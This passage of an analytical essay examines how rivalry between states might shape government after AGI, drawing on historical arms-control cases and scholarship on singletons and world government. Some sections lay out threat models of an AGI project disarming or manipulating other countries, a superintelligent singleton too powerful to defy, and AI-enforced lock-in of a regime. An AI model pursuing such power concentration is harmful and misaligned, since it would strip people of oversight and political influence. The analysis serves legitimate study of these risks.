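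Software that could do the work of local officials would make direct rule cheaper. If this analysis is correct, rivalry between states with AGI might therefore centralise power more than rivalry between early modern kingdoms did.

Similar pressure from outside has also produced very different governments. Acemoglu and Robinson (2017), in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, explain this with a model in which the state and civil society each invest in strength to contest the other's power. If society stays far ahead, the state remains weak. If the state gets far ahead, the result is despotism. When the two are closely matched, each has to keep investing, and the state develops even more capacity than a despotic one. In the model, a state can therefore become strong without crushing its society, but only while citizens can keep up. If AGI multiplied the state's strength and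 made strikes ineffective, the contest could end in despotism even where the two sides had been balanced for centuries.

Competition between states was also not enough to bring about religious freedom, as the economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama argue in Cato Unbound's *Competition Among States Wasn’t Sufficient for Religious Liberty* (2019). European rulers persecuted religious minorities for centuries while the continent had many competing states. Johnson and Koyama give more weight to a change in how states governed. Weak rulers relied on religion for legitimacy and set different rules for different groups, while stronger ones could apply general rules to everyone.

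### Small states that survive

Competition between states has not quickly eliminated every state that was weak in war. Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868 to save money and is still independent. San Marino, Monaco and Andorra have also survived for centuries among neighbours that could easily have conquered them.

The survival of small states depends heavily on what larger states do. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out the following year. A small state can be safe because powerful states enforce a rule against conquest, because rivals balance each other, or because its territory isn't worth conquering. This protection could disappear if the powerful states changed their minds.

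Micro-states also control a negligible part of the world's land and wealth. Selection changes the share of the total that each state holds, so a few small states can survive even when selection is strong among the states that hold nearly everything. Their survival does show that a society can lose a competition without being destroyed. A human community that kept a secure territory in a world run by machines would meet the standards of survival and perhaps comfort, but not of political influence over the rest of the world.

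Trade may keep larger states, too, from all converging on the same institutions. *Institutional Specialization* presents a model in which countries with opposite institutions depend on each other. Good institutions require rulers to share power and the income that comes with it. Where many groups already share power, each matters less and can demand less, so extending the rule of law further means giving up less income than it would where few people hold power. Some countries therefore specialise in goods that need the rule of law, while others keep extractive governments, and trade between them sustains both. The paper's evidence comes from the change from sail to steam in nineteenth-century shipping, and its summary calls that evidence only "suggestive". Such diversity would let good government survive in some places, but people elsewhere would still live under extractive governments.

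### New technology under rivalry

Competition has had a clearer effect on the adoption of technology. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad examined two centuries of technology adoption to see whether countries adopted new technologies faster when international power was less concentrated in a few countries. One common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each country's share of total power. Five countries with 20% each score 0.20, while one with 60% and four with 10% each score 0.40.

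They found that countries did adopt technology faster when concentration was lower. They attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion, and found that government policies to promote technology were related to concern about rising competition. They describe the effect of concentration as "temporally causal", which in statistics of this kind usually means that changes in the supposed cause come first and help to predict the effect. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. There is also only one international system, so two centuries contain few independent changes in concentration, and several of them coincided with major wars.

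If the finding carries over, competitive pressure after AGI would depend partly on how many countries had it. If one country held most of the computing power, the others would be under less pressure to adopt each new system, because they would have less hope of catching up and less to fear from one another. However, they would be dependent on the leading country.

Dafoe uses Japan to show how rivalry can force a society to abandon a choice. He says the Tokugawa government, which ruled for about 250 years from the early seventeenth century, gathered gunmakers in one place and paid them to stop making guns. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons and said that he would return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government sent people abroad to learn Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice lasted only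 until Western powers forced a different one.

Historians dispute how completely Tokugawa Japan gave up firearms, since many villagers kept guns for hunting and protecting crops, but the country was clearly forced to open. The case also shows that isolation can preserve a society's choice for a long time. The sea gave Japan a defensive advantage by making it hard to invade, but steamships and better guns later reduced that protection.

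Dafoe's British example is less convincing. He says that small local power stations suited Britain's tradition of local government and lasted until the Second World War, when they became too expensive and the country adopted a national grid. But in 1926, Parliament had already created the body that built the grid, so the war cannot explain the decision, though the cost of local systems still mattered.

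Military competition can matter even when wars are infrequent. Dafoe thinks governments imagine a future defeat and reform before it happens, much as aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels to avoid learning from crashes. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a reform motivated by fear of conquest can look the same as one motivated by admiration for a powerful neighbour. Dafoe also concedes that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, although warnings of falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics.

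### What rivalry can do to citizens

In "Anarchy as Architect" (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this reasoning to how states treat their own people. Anarchy here means that there is no authority above states. States in this condition have to keep up with their rivals, so competition pushes them towards the internal structure that helps them most, even if it harms their citizens. Which structure helps most depends on the technology of the time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the framework as a competitive filter that limits which institutions are viable.

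The argument can explain why states treat their people well, not only why they treat them badly. When armies need millions of literate soldiers and factories need skilled workers, a state that starves or terrorises its people weakens itself. When machines can do both jobs, looking after people adds nothing to the state's strength. How much this matters depends on what looking after them costs. The $10-a-day basic income would take about 30% of world output today, which would give a dangerous advantage to a rival that spent nothing on its people. In an economy ten times as large, it would take only 3%, and the rival's advantage would be small. To eliminate every state with a 3% handicap, competition would have to be much harsher than what Liechtenstein has survived.

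Weapons can also directly change the balance between rulers and ruled. Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender studied the spread of 29 arms technologies in *Jumping the Gun* (2023) and found that more advanced arms made autocracies less likely to democratise. Countries that industrialised late could import modern weapons while they were still poor, so their rulers could suppress revolts more easily than European monarchs had. Any such comparison has to separate the effect of the weapons from the reasons threatened rulers buy them. The finding may understate the danger after AGI, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd and automated forces would not.

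Liam Patell argued in his workshop reply to MacInnes that the condition for sustaining cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how two competing states could preserve their citizens' welfare. The following example illustrates the idea but is not Patell's model. Suppose two governments care about both security and their citizens. Each gets 10 a year if both look after their people and 6 if both squeeze them to pay for weapons. If only one squeezes its people, it gets 13 and its rival gets 3. If each responds to a lapse by squeezing its own people in every later year, both can keep looking after them as long as they value next year's payoff at least (13 − 10)/(13 − 6), or about 0.43, times as much as this year's.

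The example works only if governments value their citizens' welfare. If they cared only about the military balance, neither would lose anything when both squeezed their citizens, because the balance would stay the same. Each government must also be able to respond to the other's lapse before the other wins outright. Both would still have to pay for enough arms to deter conquest, as in Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*.

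The number of states matters because one defection may be enough to make the others defect too. If each state has an independent 95% chance of keeping to the arrangement in a given year, the chance that all of them do is 90% with two states but only 36% with 20. An equilibrium between two superpowers could therefore fail when a third power caught up. Two powers that agreed to protect their citizens would also have a reason to prevent anyone else from catching up, even if it harmed people in other countries.

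### Soldiers, taxpayers and the vote

The most worrying inference from this history is that if states extended rights because they needed soldiers and taxpayers, they may withdraw those rights when they need neither. Some reforms fit the premise well. In 1918, about two years after introducing conscription, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

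Elsewhere, military need was neither sufficient nor necessary for expanding political rights. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without holding free elections. Japan introduced conscription in 1873 but did not give all adult men the vote until 1925. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it was at peace and did not conscript them. Campaigns for the vote and changing beliefs about who deserved it must explain part of the record.

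Historians and economists also point to elites' fear of revolution, which may have persuaded them to share power before they lost it. Others emphasise rising incomes and education. These explanations weaken the claim that rights came only from military competition, but AGI could reduce the influence of these causes too. A government with automated police has less reason to fear revolution, and one whose economy runs without skilled workers has less reason to pay for schools. Beliefs about equality depend less directly on labour, so they might last longer.

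States with large oil revenues offer a partial preview, because their governments can collect money without taxing most of their citizens. Several Gulf monarchies give citizens generous services but little say in how the country is run. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one, so institutions can outlast a change in where the government's money comes from, at least for half a century. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway's case doesn't show what would happen if its government needed none of this.

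Being able to leave can also protect people. *Interstate Competition and Political Stability* models rulers who provide public goods because workers and capital would otherwise move abroad. Citizens then have less reason to fight for democracy, and rulers have less reason to oppose it, so the political system changes less often. In data since the Second World War, levels of democracy changed less often in countries whose neighbours were financially open, as the model predicts. But financial openness mainly measures how easily money can leave, and the difference between money and people would matter a great deal after AGI. A resident who pays $15,000 a year in tax and uses $10,000 of services is worth keeping. If the same resident pays no tax after AGI, the treasury saves $10,000 a year when they emigrate, and no other country has a financial reason to take them in.

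Foreign governments can protect citizens more directly. *Changing state structures* argues that social scientists have paid too little attention to outsiders who deliberately alter another country's institutions. The American-led occupation of Japan after 1945, for example, produced a new constitution and gave women the vote. The United States and its allies later supported other democracies through alliances, trade and international organisations. Citizens can receive this kind of help even if they aren't useful as workers or soldiers, but only if a powerful state wants to give it. An autocracy with the strongest AI could use the same methods to keep other autocrats in power.

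## Long trends towards larger states, and the case for a single authority

Rivalry between states has also reduced their number over the long run, because strong states absorbed weak ones. If this continued until one authority remained, competition between states would end, and the result would be one kind of singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton by its ability to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

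A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to defy. It could also exist without a government. If most people followed a moral code that told them to favour others who followed it, and they could check who did, everyone else would gain by adopting it. The code could then spread to everyone and enforce itself. Bostrom counts this as a singleton if the code coordinates behaviour across the whole world. A singleton also doesn't have to manage daily life. A machine could guarantee security and leave almost everything else to the people and countries under it.

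### Fewer states, then more

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC. It now has about 200. If about 50 million people were alive in 1000 BC, units averaged about 80 people, so most must have been bands or villages. Carneiro's figure is a rough reconstruction, but even if it is several times too high or too low, the number of units has still fallen.

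A fall from 600,000 to 200 in 3,000 years means the number halved about every 260 years. At that rate, only one unit would be left in about 2,000 years. Since 1945, however, the number has risen. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, mainly because the European colonial empires, and later the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, broke up. Some independent states did not join at the start, so these figures exaggerate the increase. The largest states have also become smaller relative to the world. Qing China ruled about a third of the world's people in 1800, while India, the most populous country today, has about 18%.

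The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explain the size of countries as a trade-off. A large country has a big home market and can spread the cost of defence over more taxpayers, but it has to govern people who want different things. When trade is open and conquest is rare, small countries lose less by being small, so independence becomes practical for more groups. If AGI brought back the threat of conquest, larger states would regain their advantage.

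Even a strong trend towards larger states might stop at a few giant rivals that never unite. If Tilly was right that rulers built states to fight other states, a world state would lack the foreign enemy that persuaded earlier populations to pay taxes and obey.

### Wendt's argument for a world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) gives a reason to expect the last step too. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* starts from people's desire to be recognised as equals. Groups denied this recognition resist, and where no authority stands above states, resistance can lead to war. As weapons become more destructive, states have more reason to accept rules and eventually to defend one another. But a state can still break a promise of mutual defence, so weaker groups remain insecure. Wendt concludes that only a world state, with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence,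 would be stable. National armies could still exist under its collective command.

Wendt describes five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and a world state. He accepts that the process can stall for long periods and that many paths lead to the same end. This makes the theory hard to test, since a century without progress would count only as a delay. Vaughn Shannon objects in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) that Wendt both neglects human choice and relies on it, since leaders and citizens have to want each step and could want something else. Wendt's view is unusual among scholars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, practically nobody in these debates even endorses setting up a coercive, centralised world government.

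AGI also weakens Wendt's premise that unequal orders are unstable because the people at the bottom can resist. A government with automated police and soldiers could deny them recognition indefinitely. A world state might still form, but it could last without treating anyone as an equal.

### Union and conquest

Countries could form a world authority by agreement. The thirteen American states formed a federal union between 1787 and 1790, but they shared a language and had recently fought a war on the same side. The European Union's 27 members have a common market and court, but they keep their own armies and can leave, as Britain did in 2020. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, so another catastrophe could increase support for a stronger body. Countries would still face a commitment problem, because a country that gives up its weapons cannot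 easily take them back if the union breaks its promises.

Nobody has conquered the world. The Mongol Empire covered about a sixth of all land but had split into rival khanates by the end of the thirteenth century, and coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler. Nuclear weapons have since made conquering a major power far more dangerous. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers in *AGI and World Government* (2026) how the first project to build AGI could still come to rule the world. The project's board would decide whom the AGI obeyed. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm other countries without bloodshed, or manoeuvre them into doing what it wanted.

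Whether this could happen depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how well the project can manage without outsiders. Rivals might threaten war, withhold parts for making chips, steal the model or bomb the data centres. A private company would be the least likely to succeed, since its own government could monitor it and take it over.

Forethought argues that the prospect of an accidental world government strengthens the case for giving the first project to a coalition of democracies, under an interim agreement that members must later renegotiate. Voting shares would be fixed, because if they followed population, a country of 50 million in a coalition of 800 million could create a billion digital citizens and gain 58% of the votes. But if populations later diverged, fixed shares could leave many people with very little representation.

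The case for excluding other countries is more contentious. Forethought points out that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented by a factor of a hundred million, while extending the vote from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about another factor of ten. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the likely member countries. These points support starting with democracies if the alternative is autocracy. But most of the world's population would get a government they had no part in choosing, so the proposal includes benefits for outsiders and assurances about their sovereignty.

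### One country outgrowing the rest

A country might also become dominant by outgrowing the others, without attacking them or asking them to join it. Suppose it begins with a quarter of world output and grows 30% a year while the others grow 10%.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 5 | 93 | 121 | 43% |
| 10 | 345 | 195 | 64% |
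| 15 | 1,280 | 313 | 80% |
| 20 | 4,751 | 505 | 90% |

The leader's output relative to everyone else's grows by a factor of 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18, each year. This ratio has to rise from 1/3 to 9, a 27-fold increase, which takes ln 27 / ln 1.18, or about 20 years. In that time the other countries become almost seven times as rich, so they could lose nearly all their relative power without having a recession.

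The example assumes a gap in growth rates that lasts for two decades. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which it calls speculative and tentative, examines where the gap might come from. Once machines can do all work, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output. Growth could then speed up as an economy gets larger. In a simple version, output is

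*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is initial output, *k* sets the strength of the feedback and *t* is time. Take two economies of 25 and 20, with *k* = 0.002. The larger one starts growing at 5% a year and the smaller at 4%. After 15 years their outputs are 100 and 50, and after 19 years they are 500 and 83. The formula reaches infinity in year 20, so it can describe only a limited period of growth. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

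Trade can keep a leading country from outgrowing the rest of the world. If the leader has 25% of world output and the other countries trade freely, they form an economy three times as large and outgrow the leader. Forethought therefore concludes that, if everyone gained AGI at the same time, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. A lead in AI could raise a country's share above that threshold. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

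Dependence on imports is another obstacle, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output cut off trade and everyone's output fell by two thirds. The leader would still have 60% of the total, and if its economy doubled every year, it would regain its earlier output in about 19 months. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get favourable terms. Trade dependence is therefore a much better safeguard at today's growth rates than it would be in a very fast-growing economy.

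Forethought finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Copying a discovery is easier than making one, which helped Japan and China catch up in the twentieth century. American AI systems would also generate more revenue if they could work with factories and workers abroad. An AI company might tell a German factory how to build better robots, which Germany could then use to build more. If diffusion raised the other countries' growth in the table from 10% to 20%, the leader would need 41 years to reach 90%. If those countries matched the leader's growth rate after ten years, the leader would stay at 64%.

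To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power, or an alliance that extended today's chip export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind, might do so. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets would leak much less once AI systems did the research, because there would be no human researchers to bribe or recruit. In that case, even a small country with a long enough head start might succeed, unless others attacked it or imposed a severe embargo.

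Forethought deliberately excludes military intervention from its analysis, although intervention may be the main obstacle. In the example, the other countries begin with three times the leader's output, are level with it in less than seven years, and have about a ninth as much after 20. Their best chance of stopping the leader would be near the beginning, through war or the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A promise by the leader to leave them alone later would face the commitment problem.

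A lead could also disappear when the leader reached the limits of technology and others caught up, but resources in space could make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed the solar system while it was ahead could hold nearly all the available energy. The existing lead would become permanent even if each country claimed space only in proportion to its economy. In *How to make the future better*, the philosopher William MacAskill gives this as a reason to settle early how space resources can be claimed.

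### How AI could make an order permanent

AGI systems need not age or let their goals drift, as Assadi notes, so they could also keep a government's aims fixed. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define lock-in as a sharp drop in uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run, so a society could lock in its basic values and still change in many other ways.

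MacAskill sets out their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) with the example of a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, and ensures that all military and police robots obey the AGI. It also stores copies of the AGI in several places. If later versions interpret the constitution differently, the power can load the original AGI and ask it to check them. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

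Preserving the copies would be the easy part. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage each year, and every year engineers compare all the copies and restore any that differ from the majority. With five copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is about one in 100,000. With 15, it is below one in a trillion. This protects against random errors, but not against a hidden flaw that every copy shares or an insider who can alter them all. The original AGI would also have to apply its rules to situations that nobody imagined when it was trained, and it would preserve any mistake in the constitution along with everything else. Nobody can yet give an AI system goals nearly as reliably as this plan requires.

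MacAskill adds other ways control could last. Rulers might live indefinitely or copy themselves. They might also design the next generation, most of which would probably be AI, to approve of the regime. Such a dictatorship could do without secret police, since no one would want to rebel. Once society had invented nearly everything it ever would, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power.

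He expects short-lived control to turn into lasting control through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. This works only if the risk of failure falls quickly enough. If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each of these periods, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten of them, about 10,000 years in total. If the risk started at 10% and halved each time, its chance of lasting forever would be about 81%.

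MacAskill personally estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the long-run future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Constant change in the past does not refute this estimate, because the causes of that change might end, but no institution has yet lasted on such a scale.

### What a single authority could prevent, and what it could do

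A singleton could end arms races and wasteful competition for space. The direct savings would be modest, since the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put military spending in 2024 at about $2.7 trillion, or roughly 90 cents a day per person. Avoiding a war that could kill billions would matter far more. A singleton could also stop power-maximising agents from arising or spreading, and Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this kind of control.

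Carlsmith also finds central control frightening. To prevent rivals from arising, an authority would need great foresight and would have to suppress some of them before they did any harm. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who support central control tend to picture their favourite version of it, but they might get a totalitarian state, or an incompetent one that blocks newcomers as guilds and monopolies do. Carlsmith considers uncontrolled competition a serious danger too, and whether control is worth the risk depends on which authority would emerge.

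Suppose any government has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny. With ten equally large independent states, a tenth of humanity would live under tyranny on average. With one world state, the average is the same, but there is a 10% chance that everyone would. Recovery would also be harder. Bostrom notes that people can flee a badly run state, copy ideas from a better one or receive help from abroad, and that more successful rivals may overtake it. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton. MacAskill thinks that people who seize global power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, which could make the average worse too.

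Well-meaning rulers could also do lasting harm. A world government that had fixed the prevailing morality of 1750 would have kept slavery legal. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without their elders' convictions, in which case designing those generations could end that progress. A good singleton could reduce the danger by preserving different societies, as Bostrom suggests, or by enforcing only a few rules. Forethought's interim arrangement would leave time for reflection, but escape velocity applies to it too. A temporary government that controlled superintelligence would have the means to stay in power and plenty of reasons to claim it was too soon to step down.

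Humans would probably be more likely to survive under a singleton that wanted them to live than in a world of armed rivals, because it could prevent wars and ban the most dangerous technologies. If it did not want them to live, they would have nowhere to escape to. Their material comfort would also depend on its goals. With no rival to fear, it could spare the resources to support everyone, but it would lose nothing by neglecting them.

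Political influence is the hardest standard for a singleton to meet. Only democratic singletons meet it at all, and they would have to keep an AI-run army obedient to voters who had no other way to make it obey. Human values could persist under any singleton that held them. A singleton would protect those values from competition better than any other arrangement, so it matters a great deal whose values they are and whether later generations could still correct them.

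## Case histories of international restraint

Rival states have sometimes agreed to limit or give up a technology while remaining independent, so world government is not the only way to stop harmful competition. Assadi's condition of strong multilateral coordination would require states to exercise such restraint reliably. Researchers who write about AI agreements often look for lessons in the attempts to control nuclear weapons, battleships, biological weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The results ranged from near-complete success to a ban that one of its leading signatories secretly broke for about twenty years.

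### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how quickly its government took up a proposal that would normally have seemed naive. In March a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended that an international agency control atomic energy, owning the uranium mines and running the dangerous plants itself. Any national plant of that kind would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge whether it was peaceful.

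According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union replied with a plan for countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons before agreeing on controls.

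Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own bomb project while the United States stayed armed. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly without knowing whether anyone was secretly building bombs. In a world with no other atomic weapons, a state that hid ten would have had a huge advantage. This commitment problem was unusually severe because a small breach could have been decisive.

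The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and it tested its first bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and the American administration had lost any hope it had in the plan by mid-1946. Some of the plan's American supporters had been cynical about it from the start.

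A better design might therefore not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock to the decision-makers could have changed the outcome. They think the case is better evidence of how governments form policy under such pressure than of the odds of success.

### The non-proliferation bargain

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being but promised to work towards disarmament. In return for access to civilian nuclear technology, the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. A member that cheated could gain protection against a stronger enemy, but its neighbours might then want bombs too.

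*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance by examining whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Completeness is harder to establish. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material but missed a large secret programme, part of it at the site they were visiting. The agency later asked members to accept wider inspections.

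If the agency finds a breach, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Years of sanctions have not made it disarm. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

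In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined in 1991. The treaty is probably only part of the reason the number has stayed low. American alliances gave Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own weapons, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret programmes.

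Disarmament, the nuclear powers' side of the bargain, has gone less well. SIPRI reports that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome document.

### Limits on the largest arsenals

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated estimate, puts the peak number of warheads at about 70,300 in 1986. By the beginning of 2026 there were about 12,187, or 83% fewer. Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended. The treaties of that period helped the United States and Russia carry out cuts that both already wanted, although officials often credit arms control for the reduction.

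Those treaties also showed that rivals could solve difficult verification problems. A 1987 agreement banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the two as identical from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so American inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector, without seeing inside.

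New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Cheating would have brought little advantage, because 100 extra warheads would not have stopped the other side from retaliating. SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* lists the treaty's compliance checks, which included 18 on-site inspections and two data exchanges a year.

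The inspections stopped in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation because of American support for Ukraine, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. The limits still held fairly well, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. American officials concluded from satellites and other intelligence that Russia had not exceeded them on a large scale, though it may have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024.

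New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year, without verification, but the United States did not accept. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* records that Russian officials then said they would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Either country could abandon this informal restraint quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, and that loading their existing missiles and bombers to capacity would nearly double the two arsenals.

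China is a further obstacle to a new treaty. It has about 620 warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia, but the number is growing each year, and the United States wants China to accept limits too. Suppose the United States insists on having as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia insists on having as many as the United States. Both demands can be met only if China has no warheads, so there may be no ratio that satisfies three rivals even when one would satisfy two.

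On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). In a small sign of movement, President Xi did not repeat China's traditional condition that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates. Meanwhile usable stockpiles have begun to grow again. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the total rose by roughly 130 warheads in the year to January 2026.

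### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large new fleets. The navy took nearly a third of Japan's national budget in 1921. At a conference in Washington that winter, the three countries agreed with France and Italy to scrap ships, to build almost no battleships for ten years, and to accept fixed limits on total tonnage.

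| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Battleship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. Its naval planners believed that a fleet needed to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defender's to attack with confidence. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's at 70%, and 1.67 times as large at 60%. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made Japan harder to attack. American codebreakers had also read Japan's telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60%.

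A country that broke the limits could gain a stronger fleet, but doing so would be expensive and slow, since a battleship took three or four years to build. The treaty provided for no inspections, but each country had to tell the others when it laid down a major ship and how large it would be, and naval attachés and spies watched the shipyards. There was no formal penalty for cheating, but the United States' ability to outbuild everyone else if the treaty collapsed served as the deterrent.

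The limits on battleships held, but competition moved to cruisers. The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, so navies built many of almost that size. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japanese nationalists considered the new terms a humiliation, and one of them shot the prime minister, who later died of his wounds.

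Countries also lied about the tonnage of their ships, which foreign observers could easily count but not weigh. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the limit by more than 1,000 tons. Japan declared its Mogami class at 8,500 tons, built the ships considerably heavier, and later replaced their guns with larger ones.

Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which therefore ended two years later. In 1937 it began building two battleships of about 64,000 tons each, well above the treaty's limit of 35,000. It hid them behind screens, and American intelligence underestimated them until well into the Second World War.

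Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the Washington treaty relatively successful and notes that it limited ships that did not yet exist. The treaty saved money and postponed an expensive naval race for about 14 years. It could not survive a change in one member's aims, but Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving, and new battleships took longer than that to build, so its rivals had time to start building too.

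### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and has no end date. The United States gave up little by joining, because it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and still had nuclear weapons. The ban also served its interests, since cheap biological weapons could have helped weaker countries threaten it.

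Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention but greatly expanded their own weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines, ran much of it. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Cheating gave the Soviet Union a type of weapon that its main rival, the United States, had given up, and carried little risk of exposure.

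The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. Foreign scientists could not visit until the 1990s, when they mapped the cases and found that most lay in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By then a senior Soviet scientist had defected and described the weapons programme, and President Yeltsin had admitted it, but nobody punished Russia for two decades of violations.

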